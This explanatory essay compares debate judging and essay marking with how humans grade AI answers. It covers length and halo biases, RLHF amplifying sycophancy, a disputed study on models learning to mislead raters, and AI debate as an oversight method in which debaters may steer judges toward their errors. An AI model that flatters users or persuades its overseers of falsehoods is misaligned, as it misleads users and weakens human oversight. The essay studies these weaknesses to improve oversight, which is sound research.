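# What debate judging, essay marking and peer review teach about grading AI arguments

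## Persuasive arguments, correct answers and the tools for grading them

Grading an argument means judging how good it is and recording that judgement as a mark or a verdict. Teachers grade essays and debate judges grade speeches. Since the late 2010s, AI developers have also relied on people to compare AI systems' answers, and have used those people's choices to train the systems. All of these graders face the difficulty that an argument can be well presented but wrong.

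Suppose a grader is marking two answers to the question of why New York is colder in January than in July. The first is one sentence: "The northern half of the Earth leans away from the Sun in January, so it gets weaker light and shorter days." The second fills three paragraphs under a bold heading. Its writer cites Kepler's finding that the Earth moves round the Sun on an ellipse, then argues that winter comes when the planet is farthest out, at about 152 million kilometres, because less heat reaches us. The short answer is right, and the long one is wrong because the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January and reaches 152 million kilometres in July. A grader who has forgotten this may well give the short answer five out of ten and the long one eight.

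### Style, tone, sourcing and substance

Several features of the long answer could have influenced that grader. Style covers wording, length and layout, which here includes the three paragraphs and the heading. Tone is the confidence or warmth of the writing, and the long answer expresses no doubt. Sourcing means quotations and citations. The mention of Kepler is accurate, but his ellipse can't be used to work out in which month the Earth is farthest away. Substance is whether the premises are true, the inference is sound and the conclusion is right. The long answer reasonably infers a wrong conclusion from a true premise about the ellipse and a false one about January.

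Graders can find it hard to say what they responded to in an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain the choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer the person had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, comparing answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, picked a hesitant one that connected the name with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Participants could not see the two answers side by side when they explained a swapped choice, so the experiment tests how people explain choices more than how well they choose.

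### Rubrics, marks and comparisons

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with levels or points, that a grader uses to score a piece of work. On the winter question, a teacher might give six points for the correct cause, two for clarity and two for the use of sources. Analytic scoring gives each criterion a separate mark and then combines the marks, while holistic scoring gives the whole piece one overall mark. In comparative judgement, graders choose the better of two pieces instead of giving marks, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking.

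With the teacher's rubric, a grader who knows some astronomy would give the polished answer no points for the cause and at most four points in total. The rubric helps much less if the grader does not know the cause. The answer looks careful, so the grader assumes it is also accurate. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the marks for others. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's work of 1920.

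Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a pattern of this kind in chatbot ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023. Each person scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100, then rated their favourite on qualities such as factuality. Of the text features measured, length had the strongest association with the scores, with one standard deviation of extra length going with 5.56 more points. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative (a standardised coefficient of 0.09), whereas the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual content, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01). Both coefficients are small, and the researchers did not check whether the answers were true. Some of the longer ones presumably did contain more facts. The same doubt applies to a newer result in *RSI Arena*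 (2026), where the median answer length of ten models correlated at 0.78 with their human ratings. People there preferred complete and detailed answers, and the lowest-rated models often gave short ones.

Organisers checking the quality of their graders usually start with reliability, which is how much graders agree with one another or with themselves. Validity is how well a mark measures the quality the organiser is interested in. The invented marks below are perfectly reliable.

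| Answer | Length in words | Correct? | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 120 | no | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 180 | yes | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 240 | no | 8 | 8 |

Both graders award one mark for every 30 words. The wrong answers average six marks and the correct ones four. An organiser who looked only at agreement would think these graders were very good, and would discover the fault only by filling in the "Correct?" column from another source. More graders with the same habit would not help, because averaging removes only errors that point in different directions.

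### How ratings become training

A school that gives too much credit for length does some harm to its pupils, but an AI developer that does so builds the error into a product. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts those preferences and gives each answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

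The Bradley-Terry model of 1952 is the usual way to turn raters' choices into numerical rewards. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that a rater picks the answer with reward r₁ is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of one means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that the reward combines everything that sways the rater, including honesty, tone, format and length. He notes in the textbook that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown. It need not be correct, because sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

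In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how optimisation affects a bias in such a reward. They study sycophancy, a model's agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra applies to any trait. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

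Suppose a model gives the long, wrong answer to the winter question 20% of the time and the short, right one 80% of the time, and raters choose the long one in 73% of comparisons. The reward gap is then one. At β = 1 the long answer's share rises to 40%, and at β = 3 it reaches 83%. Under still stronger optimisation the model almost never gives the short answer, even though the raters' preference for the long one was only moderate. If the raters had chosen at random, the gap would have been zero and the long answer's share would have stayed at 20%.

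Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. For each question in which a user stated a mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing responses earned a higher average reward. They then had a reward model pick the highest-scoring of many new responses. Picking from more candidates increased sycophancy on questions where agreement earned the higher reward and reduced it where correction did.

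Random errors in preference labels can strengthen a reward model's preference for longer answers. When Wu swapped half of the labels at random, which leaves no information in them, the correlation between answer length and reward in the trained model rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The model had nothing else to learn from the labels, so it relied more on length.

Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF already teaches models to persuade people of false answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check each answer to questions about long stories. In one set-up, training raised people's approval rate for the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code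 and found that the reward model had never seen the stories, and that the language model had seen versions cut so short that some 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the text. With full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result weakens the 2024 paper as evidence about normal training. It also shows how much grading depends on what the grader can see, since a reward model without the story had little basis for grading an argument except how convincing it sounded.

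### Debate, consultancy and the human judge

Giving the grader the full text works for a short story, but not for material that is too long or too technical for the grader to check. AI debate is an oversight method for such cases. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers isolate what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge may question a single AI that argues for one answer.

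*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates debate with a choice of holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller could not have listed all these considerations but can follow them one at a time. Irving and Askell hypothesise that true and useful answers are the most convincing in such a debate, because an opponent will expose anything else.

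The hypothesis depends heavily on the judge. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It helps judges who drop a bias once somebody points it out to reach better verdicts than they could alone, but if judges welcome confirmation of a bias, debaters will supply it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people are above it. They asked social scientists to settle the question because machine-learning research could not. Because no AI system in 2019 could debate in ordinary language, they proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not.

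In Irving and Askell's prototype, two debaters, one of whom lies, see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, the only information in the game guaranteed to be true. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller regions of the picture. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because a judge could catch human liars by making both debaters name details quickly, whereas an AI might lie as fluently as it tells the truth. They also insisted on skilled debaters, since an honest debater who beats a clumsy liar may still lose to a practised one.

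AI systems can now argue at length on almost any subject, and doubts about how reliably people judge such arguments have led to a research programme. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, calls the problem "systematic human error". Its *Cognitive Science* assumes that the quality of a model's output can in principle be known, that the model has more expertise than its human raters, and that developers use the raters' judgements to align it. The raters' limited attention, faulty reasoning or moral blind spots may then introduce a consistent error into the training signal. UK AISI asks for evaluation procedures that keep this error small, and The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, invites researchers to work on them.

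UK AISI wants researchers to test remedies such as pooling the answers of several raters, giving more weight to confident ones and letting raters confer. Pooling doesn't always help because, as Irving and Askell observe, a majority vote strengthens judgement that is slightly better than chance but worsens judgement that is slightly worse. UK AISI also notes that non-experts can gauge whether to trust a human expert from surface features such as confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals. Confidence is useful evidence as long as it goes with knowledge, but training on ratings that reward confidence directly could break that connection.

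*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post, describes how a judge who rarely errs may still be unreliable in a debate. Suppose a judge errs on only 1% of ordinary questions. Debaters trained to win may steer the argument towards odd questions that lie mostly within that 1%. The post's suggested repair is to let the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, so that a claim wins only if its support does not depend on just a few answers. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the right fraction for questions without known answers. The suggestions in reply were partial estimates from better-resourced teams of judges and tuning by trial and error.

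Much of the experience with judging arguments comes from practices with other purposes, such as debate tournaments, which aim to pick a winner fairly. Organisers commonly assign the sides, and a team that argues well for a false claim can deserve to win. In oversight, the aim is to reach the true answer, so a win for the false side is an error however well that side argued. One of Irving and Askell's informal debates, on a question in theoretical computer science, shows how these two standards can conflict. The lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never noticed, and the judge sided with the liar. A tournament judge could defend that result because clearing up confusion is part of a debater's job, but for oversight it was a failure. In the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

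## Debate championships: style folded into the argument or marked on its own

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) instructs judges to treat style as part of the argument. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), where debaters are 14 to 19 years old, instead has judges give style a separate mark worth 40% of a speaker's total.

### Style as a way of conveying reasons

WUDC debates follow the British Parliamentary format, with two teams of two speakers on each side of the motion. The teams have 15 minutes to prepare, without the internet, and each speaker then talks for seven minutes. Afterwards the judges rank the four teams and give every speaker a mark out of 100. A team's rank determines how many points it earns, and organisers use the speakers' marks to break ties between teams on points.

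The first edition of WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual*, from the 2015 championship in Malaysia, counts an argument as persuasive if the speaker gives plausible reasons to think it true and important, and explains them clearly and powerfully. It calls the reasons "analysis" and the way a speaker conveys them "style", and insists that the two "are not separate criteria". Judges give no credit for a powerful sentence that offers no reason for the argument, or for a good reason they can't understand.

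Organisers have revised WUDC's *Debating & Judging Manual* since the 2015 edition. Its official page lists a major overhaul in 2021 and a current edition from the 2026 Sofia championship. The rule on style seems to have survived the overhaul, because WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023) still gives it, in almost the same words, as the British Parliamentary standard. Some details of the 2015 edition may have changed, though.

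The rule works a little like multiplying the value of a speaker's reasons by the share of them the judge catches. Suppose Ana offers reasons worth 30 points but speaks so fast that the judge catches only 90% of them, while Ben offers reasons worth 26 points and the judge catches all of them. Ana scores 27 and Ben scores 26. Better delivery could not raise Ben's score, and an eloquent speaker with no reasons would score zero.

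WUDC gives no such formula, and the comparison is too simple because WUDC also wants speakers to use style to convey how much an outcome matters. Instead of hearing that a policy will cause "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups", WUDC would rather hear that it will push some of the poorest and most neglected people into life-threatening poverty. Most listeners would agree, but "life-threatening" is also a stronger factual claim than "subsistence level". A judge who preferred the second version might find it hard to say whether the wording or the claim had made the difference.

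### The ordinary intelligent voter

WUDC asks every judge to adopt the viewpoint of an ordinary intelligent voter who is well informed and open-minded, wants to decide how to vote, and has no specialist knowledge of the topic. If judges instead reported whether a speech had persuaded them personally, results would depend heavily on who was judging, and a team with the unpopular side of a motion would start at a disadvantage.

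The voter reads newspapers often and in depth but does not read technical journals. A judge may rely on the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, but not on details of Iraqi troop movements. The limit applies whether the knowledge would help or hurt a team. If a speaker mentions the Laffer curve, an economists' diagram relating tax rates to tax revenue, without explaining it, a judge with an economics degree should give no more credit than the voter would. WUDC says the phrase amounts to "clever sounding noises" to most people. Speakers may use any facts and theories they explain, since the voter is bright enough to follow a complicated argument. The voter also comes from no particular country, so a speaker has to explain local politics even when everyone in the room is a local.

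Judges give little credit to a bare appeal to emotion or authority. Saying that a Nobel laureate supports its policy would not help a team much, though giving the laureate's reasons might help a lot. WUDC makes an exception where the emotion or authority has a rational bearing on the argument, as when a speaker describes suffering to explain why an outcome matters.

WUDC also tells judges not to reward speakers because their language "sounded intelligent", or to give credit for the number or originality of their arguments. Judges shouldn't even reward speakers just for following WUDC's own advice. The manual recommends that speakers label their points, for instance, but labelling doesn't in itself make a speaker more persuasive. Labels in a speech serve the same purpose as the bold heading on the long answer about winter.

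A strong accent is not bad style, because everyone has an accent and people only call the unfamiliar ones strong. If judges can't make out the words despite their best efforts, the accent matters for the same reason that mumbling or speaking too fast does. Otherwise it doesn't matter. Judges also have to set aside their preference for the idioms and mannerisms of their own debating circuit.

WUDC concedes that the ordinary voter is unlike most real people, and perhaps unlike any. It also warns judges against deciding that a speech was irrational rabble-rousing but that the ordinary voter would have fallen for it, because this voter does not fall for sophistry or fallacies. Judges therefore grade whether a speech ought to persuade a sensible listener, whereas the people who rate chatbot answers for RLHF mostly report which answer they liked better.

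Judges may not be able to think like this voter. A judge with a degree in economics can't forget what they learned, and a judge who finds one accent pleasant may not notice how it affects their decision. WUDC's instructions give losing teams a standard to hold judges to but can't guarantee that judges meet it.

### How an unanswered falsehood can win

WUDC judges give at least some credit to any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team rebuts it. An argument that everyone ignores remains "as true in the context of the debate" as it was when first presented.

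WSDC uses an example about electric cars to teach its judges the same rule. One team claims that UK factories produced a million electric cars last year, and the opponents don't challenge the figure. A judge who works in the field knows that the true number was 39,000, but may not reject the argument on that ground.

The rule makes sense if the aim is to be fair to the teams. A team cannot answer an objection that occurs to a judge after the speeches are over. A panel without a car expert would have reached a different result from the same speeches, so the result would depend on which judges happened to be assigned. Judges can also be wrong about their own subjects, and nobody in the debate could correct them. For similar reasons, WSDC forbids judges to penalise a team for leaving out an argument the judges like, to mark it down for rebuttals they thought of themselves, or to repair its weak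 arguments.

Under this rule, a team can win with a false claim that its opponents don't challenge. Suppose two teams debate a ban on sales of new petrol cars. The team in favour falsely says that the country already builds a million electric cars a year, so buyers will have plenty to choose from. The opponents talk only about the price of charging points. A judge who follows the rule must accept that figure, and if the argument about charging points is weak, the team in favour wins. That result is legitimate at a tournament but would count as an error in AI debate.

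Debaters who doubt an opponent's figure often can't check it. WUDC teams prepare without electronic sources. Under WSDC's *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), teams have an hour to prepare for an unseen motion and may bring dictionaries and a single-volume encyclopaedia or almanac, but no phone. Unlike some American formats, which have rules about sources, neither championship builds its debates around quoted evidence.

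An opponent can do much better when ordinary knowledge is enough to expose the error. If a team blamed New York's cold Januaries on the Earth's distance from the Sun and nobody objected, it would get credit, since a newspaper reader wouldn't find the idea wildly implausible. But an opponent who knows no astronomy could refute it by pointing out that January is midsummer in Australia, which is no nearer to the Sun than New York is.

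WUDC lets judges use their own judgment in some cases. They may discount a claim that clearly contradicts common knowledge. When a team has no chance to reply to an argument, for example when the last speaker of the debate explains something in a new way, judges have to estimate how well the argument would have survived a reply. WUDC calls this a last resort, because it partly substitutes the judge's reasoning for the debaters'.

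### The World Schools mark sheet

A World Schools debate has one team on each side. On each team, three speakers talk for eight minutes each, and one of them then gives a four-minute reply. Judges mark each speech out of 100 for content (40 marks), style (40) and strategy (20), and mark the reply out of 50.

Content covers the arguments and the rebuttal. Style covers pace, volume, tone of voice, choice of words, eye contact and gestures. Under WSDC rules, style doesn't include accent, any harshness or pitch of voice that a speaker can't change, or whether the speaker uses cards or sheets of paper. Strategy covers the choices a team makes to win, such as how it interprets the motion and divides its time. A speaker can earn strategy marks for finding the right issues even if they analyse them poorly.

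Suppose that Ana and Ben give their speeches at this championship.

| Speaker | Content (of 40) | Style (of 40) | Strategy (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 25 | 14 | 69 |
| Ben | 26 | 31 | 14 | 71 |

Ana is four marks ahead on content, but Ben is six ahead on style, so he finishes two marks ahead overall. On this sheet, one extra mark for style makes up for one missing mark for content, whatever the speech was about. Style could not make up for content in this way if it counted only as a means of getting reasons across.

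*Judge's Guide*, a handout for judges of World Schools debates, gives 60 to 80 as the range for a main speech and about 70 as the average. It reserves marks below 65 for speakers who misbehave, so almost every speech falls within 15 marks, and a difference of two marks matters more than it seems to. The handout also shortens the description of style to eye contact, hand gestures and the emotions of the speech. It omits the warning about accents, so a judge who read nothing else might never learn that accent is supposed to be irrelevant.

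But Ben's lead does not settle who wins, because WSDC judges choose the winner before they fill in the marks. They list the main issues in the debate, decide which team won each one, weigh the issues against one another and reach a verdict. WSDC tells them to base the verdict on reasoned argument, as the ordinary intelligent voter would see it. The marks come afterwards, as "a mathematical expression of your decision". Style makes up 40% of a speaker's mark, but it may have much less influence on the verdict of a judge who follows the instructions. It may also have more, since an overall judgement has no fixed weights.

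Each judge's marks must still agree with that judge's verdict. Suppose the judge thinks Ana's team won, and the other speakers on the two teams tie, so Ana's and Ben's marks decide the totals. WSDC does not allow the judge to submit 69 for Ana and 71 for Ben. The judge has to review the marks, and could cut Ben's style mark from 31 to 28, which lowers his total to 68. If 31 was an honest mark for Ben's delivery, 28 is too low, because the judge has changed it to fit an opinion of the arguments. The halo effect can also let that opinion alter the style mark, but here the judge alters it deliberately to satisfy a rule.

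At least three judges hear each debate, and under the WSDC rules the team with most of their votes wins, regardless of total marks. If two judges put Ana's team ahead by one mark and the third puts Ben's team ahead by ten, Ana's team wins by two votes to one, although Ben's team has eight more marks in total. A judge who is dazzled by a speaker can therefore take at most one vote from the other team. Organisers rank teams by average marks only when the teams are tied on both wins and judges' votes.

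### Low-point wins

A low-point win is a victory for the team with fewer speaker marks. *Judge's Guide* and WSDC forbid low-point wins, but many tournaments allow them in American formats such as Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one debate about values.

Where low-point wins are possible, the judge can leave Ana on 69 and Ben on 71 and still declare Ana the winner. The verdict shows which side had the better case and the marks show who spoke better, so the judge doesn't have to adjust a style mark to make the totals match the verdict. Debaters also get more useful feedback, since Ben learns that he lost because of his arguments rather than his delivery.

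An organiser could also count each judge's low-point wins. A judge who has never awarded one in a hundred debates may be choosing winners by their delivery, but the record could also arise because better speakers often have better arguments. Under the WSDC rule the organiser can't make this check, since every ballot has the winning team ahead on points.

A separate verdict doesn't help if Ben's delivery swayed the judge in reaching it. A judge who votes for Ben's team and gives it the higher marks may sincerely believe that its arguments were stronger. Researchers have to look at patterns across many debates to find out whether judges make this kind of mistake.

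### Gender and speaker scores

Emma Pierson, in the *Monash Debating Review* (2013), analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 university tournaments: the European championships from 2001 to 2013 and the 2013 world championship. Men scored an average of 1.2 points more per round than women, a gap far too consistent to be chance. But women outscored men at the 2002 and 2003 European championships, and men on mixed teams scored only 0.2 points more than their partners.

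Experience is one likely cause of the gap. Speakers scored about 1.8 points more per round for each previous European championship they had attended, and the men had attended more. For experience to explain the whole 1.2-point gap, the men would need to have attended about two-thirds of a championship more on average. When Pierson multiplied the men's actual lead in each year by the effect of experience, much of the gap remained. She adds that attendance records are an imperfect measure of experience, so the calculation may understate its contribution.

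The other cause she considered is bias among judges. For each judge at the two 2013 championships, she compared the scores the judge gave women with the scores other judges gave the same women, and did the same for men. No individual judge's result was statistically significant after she corrected for the number of judges tested. Without that correction, 20% of judges at the European championship and 17% at the world championship had significant results, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Among the seventeen judges who worked at both events, those who favoured one gender at the first tended to favour the same gender at the second.

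These results suggest that some judges have stable preferences, but not that the preferences add up to a penalty for women, because some judges leaned towards women. The test compares judges only with their colleagues, so it would miss a penalty that every judge applied.

Women also scored about 0.6 points above their own tournament average on nine motions related to gender. They may have known more about those topics and given better speeches, or judges may have found the same arguments more convincing when women made them. Pierson notes that nobody can tell which from the scores, and recommends an experiment in which judges hear identical speeches from men and women.

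Scores also don't record what the speakers said. *Words Matter?* (Nguyễn, 2021) partly fills that gap with 1,517 transcripts of speeches from leading university tournaments. The women again scored lower on average. They used a more personal style than the men, hedged more and had more non-fluencies (hesitations and broken phrases). When Nguyễn compared speakers within the same debate, she found no robust evidence that judges applied different standards to men and women, except for non-fluencies. Panels with more women were harsher towards female speakers, which counts against the simple idea that male judges favour men.

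Nguyễn concludes that the gap comes from differences in the speeches. That makes outright discrimination a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the scores were valid. If judges take marks off every speaker who hedges, women will lose more marks because they hedge more. Under WUDC's rule, those deductions would be right only if the hedges made the reasons harder to follow. But a hedge can also make a claim more accurate, and then the judges would be marking down the better argument for its tone. Pierson notes that listeners probably find confident and tall speakers more persuasive. If so, a judge who honestly reports being persuaded could disadvantage women without holding any opinion about them.

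### Judges from the same region

Judges may also favour the speaking style they grew up with. In *Rooting for the Home Team* (2013), Falkenstien looked at the early knock-out rounds of the world championships in Manila and Berlin, where half the teams in each debate go through. She picked out debates in which at least two judges came from one team's region of the world and none came from another's. The team with judges from its region advanced 64% of the time, and the team without them 20%. In Berlin, where she could identify the experienced judges the organisers had recruited, teams with two such judges advanced 72% of the time, and teams with none 16%.

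Deliberate favouritism does not explain all of these results. Two biased judges could outvote one, so a team with two recruited judges from its region should have advanced more often than a team with one. In 26 such match-ups in Berlin, each side advanced exactly half the time. Falkenstien thinks it more likely that judges find a familiar style easier to follow, and that the panel's discussion corrects for this as long as each team has someone to speak up for it. The panel may stop discussing a team that has no judge from its region.

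But regions that produce strong teams may also produce many strong judges, and then teams with judges from their region would win more often even without bias. Falkenstien replies that lower-ranked teams also advanced more often with a regional judge (40% of the time, against 25% without one), but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be chance. The main comparison covers only 50 cases. Organisers also did not assign judges at random. About 31% of North American teams in these rounds had no judge from their region, against 5% of European teams, so the effect of the judges is hard to separate from differences between the teams.

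A tournament could easily test Falkenstien's explanation by drawing knock-out panels at random from the qualified judges. WSDC instead bars judges from debates involving their own nation's team as a precaution. This prevents the most obvious form of loyalty from affecting the result, but a judge from a neighbouring country may have much the same taste in speeches as the judge who was barred.

### Audience votes in 118 debates

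Studies of gender and region look for the influence of things that should not count. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) instead examines how well content and style together predict who wins. It uses transcripts of 118 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which panels of experts argue before a live audience. The audience, rather than trained judges, voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won. If support for a motion rises from 30% to 45% while opposition rises from 40% to 50%, the side in favour wins by 15 points to 10, even though more people still oppose the motion than support it.

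The researchers' program first divided each transcript into topics. In a debate on the death penalty, one topic might be the execution of innocent people. The program then treated each topic as either strong or weak for each side. The data didn't label these strengths, so the program searched for the combination of strengths and language that best explained the known results. The language features included pronouns, emotional words, numbers, questions, hedges and how long a speaker spent on an opponent's points. To test the program, the researchers trained it on all but one of the debates, used it to predict the result of the one left out, and repeated this for every debate.

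With topic strength included, the program picked the winner in 73.7% of debates (87), compared with 66.1% (78) for a standard method that used only the language features. Always guessing the side in favour would have been right 51% of the time, and a method that used only applause and laughter was right at most 58.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that both content and style matter to the outcome. A separate check, in which three people read the arguments without knowing who had won, gave this some support. Of the topics that made sense to them, the readers rated 44.4% as strong for the winning side and 30.1% as strong for the losing side. The readers agreed only weakly, though, which suggests that the strength of an argument is hard to judge even on paper.

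The result is weaker evidence that debates are won on the merits than the paper's title suggests. The study counts a topic as strong if it goes with winning votes, whether or not the claims made about it are true. For a new debate, the program has to infer which topics are strong from the language speakers use about them, such as "we", concrete words and negative emotion, so its measure of content depends partly on style. The 73.7% accuracy also comes from the best of several starting points. From a random start, accuracy was 67.8%, barely above the result for language alone, although the researchers report no significant difference between the starting points.

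The study also doesn't show how much style misled anyone. If good arguments tend to be made in clear, concrete language, a program could predict winners from the language even if the audience responded only to the arguments. To separate the two, researchers would have to present the same argument in different styles to different audiences, or present true and false arguments in the same style.

### GPT-4.1 against expert debaters

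The same problem affects a more recent result about AI. In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), five AI models rated debate speeches by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, above speeches by human experts. No people rated GPT-4.1's speeches.

The researchers first tested how well AI models judge. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics that IBM had collected for its Project Debater system. Human experts had given 152 of the speeches, and the rest came from Project Debater and other automatic methods. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Of the 23 models tested, some of the larger ones agreed with an individual human rater about as well as another human did. These models ranked the speeches in a similar order to people but scored weak ones much lower. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human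 experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches of about 600 words, two for each topic, and asked five of the best judges to rate them. All five preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to the experts'. One judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may have favoured a model from its own family, but that can't explain why judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches.

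Style might explain the result. The judges read transcripts of speeches that the experts had delivered aloud, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote its speeches as text, in neat paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues warn that AI judges tend to favour stylistic qualities and that human raters might have reached a different result. In their summary of the Llama judge's reasons for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches were the clearest and most coherent. WUDC would want a judge to ask whether the arguments in those speeches were also better.

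The earlier agreement with human raters does not settle that question. The researchers measured it on speeches from 2020 or before, when the automatic ones were often visibly clumsy, so a judge could rank the speeches correctly by noticing the clumsiness. Polished speeches with mediocre arguments would be a harder test. The rating scale does not settle the question either, because a single score from 1 to 5 covers relevance, style, factual accuracy and the strength of the arguments. The researchers suggest rating such qualities separately in future work. Putting the speeches into the same form before rating them would also help, for example by editing the experts' transcripts into paragraphs or having the same person read every speech aloud.

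## Quotations and citations: evidence rules in debate and sources in AI answers

In many American school and college debates, speakers support their claims by reading aloud from books, articles and reports. Opponents can ask to see the source during the round. Teams at the two world championships can seldom check a doubtful figure this way.

The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets out the rules of the largest school debate organisation in the United States. The association (NSDA) serves more than 140,000 students and coaches, and its evidence rules cover four formats, including Lincoln-Douglas.

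### What a debater must show

A debater who reads evidence must name at least the author and the year aloud. The written citation must add details such as the title, the publication, the page numbers and the author's qualifications, when the original provides them. An idea without a source counts as the debater's own opinion.

The debater must also produce the source promptly if the opponent asks for it. For a book, copies of the page containing the passage and the pages before and after it are enough. The extra pages help the opponent see whether the author qualified the statement. A debater who took the passage from a published handbook of evidence may show the handbook page instead, but is still responsible for the passage's accuracy. This is a weak point in the rules, because the handbook page shows only that the debater copied the handbook correctly.

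Debaters mark the words they read aloud. They may skip words when speaking, but they have to keep the skipped words in the written copy and may not replace them with an ellipsis. A paraphrase has to meet the same standard as a quotation, so the debater must be able to point to the lines it is based on. The NSDA doesn't admit private letters or emails from an author, partly because opponents can't easily verify them.

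Five kinds of misconduct cost a debater the round.

| Violation | What the debater did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Added or deleted words so that the author's conclusion changed significantly, or added words without brackets | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
| Non-existent evidence | Could not or would not produce the source, or produced one that lacks the passage | Loss and disqualification. A debater who produces the source within 20 minutes after the round may avoid disqualification, but the loss stands |
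| Clipping | Claimed to have read all the highlighted text but skipped parts of it | Loss and no speaker points |
| Straw argument | Presented as the author's own view a position that the author had described in order to refute or characterise it | Loss and no speaker points |
| Ellipsis | Replaced words in the written copy with an ellipsis that the original does not contain | Loss and no speaker points |

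"Non-existent" evidence includes genuine quotations that the debater can't trace. For smaller faults, such as an incomplete citation, judges may ignore the evidence, give it less weight, count the fault in their decision or do nothing.

College debaters face similar prohibitions. The National Debate Tournament's *Standing Rules* (2026) tell participants to follow the American Forensic Association's *Code of Forensics Program and Forensics Tournament Standards for College and Universities*, which bans fabricated and distorted evidence. The code counts expert opinion, statistics and examples as evidence.

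### A challenge from accusation to ruling

Suppose Ana and Ben meet in a Lincoln-Douglas debate on whether governments ought to ban new petrol cars. Ana reads a sentence from an article by Okafor, "Public chargers are reliable enough for most drivers." Ben has the article on his laptop, and in his copy the sentence is "Public chargers are *not* reliable enough for most drivers."

If Ben only tells the judge that Ana's evidence is poor, the judge weighs that remark like any other argument and the debate continues. To get a ruling, Ben has to say that he is making a formal allegation and name the violation, here distortion. The judge then stops the debate and examines the evidence from both sides.

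To challenge Ana's evidence, Ben must show the original article. In one of the NSDA's worked examples, about a missing "not", the accuser has no legitimate challenge without the source. If Ben had no copy, he could ask Ana for hers and allege non-existent evidence if she failed to produce it.

The judge compares the two texts and finds that Ana's version reverses the author's conclusion. Ana loses the debate and leaves the tournament, however well she argued. The definition of distortion doesn't require intent, so a copying mistake would have the same result. If Ana's quotation had been accurate, Ben would have lost the debate for accusing her.

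On a panel, each judge rules without consulting the others, and the majority decides. Ana's coach can appeal to the committee that tabulates the results. If the committee disqualifies her, the coach can appeal again to a referee from the national office, whose decision is final.

The penalty for a failed challenge discourages careless accusations, but it has less effect on debaters who are likely to lose anyway. If Ben has a 70% chance of winning on the arguments, a challenge improves his chances only if he is more than 70% sure that the judge will uphold it. If his chance of winning is 20%, he only needs to be more than 20% sure. A coach may also allege distortion or non-existent evidence after the debate, when a debater who has already lost has little more to lose if the allegation fails.

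### Genuine quotations that don't support the claim

The judge either passes or fails a quotation. Nothing else in Ana's speech can make up for the missing "not", whereas Ben's delivery could make up for weaker content on the World Schools mark sheet. Some AI debate experiments automate part of this check with software that marks which quotations appear in the source text.

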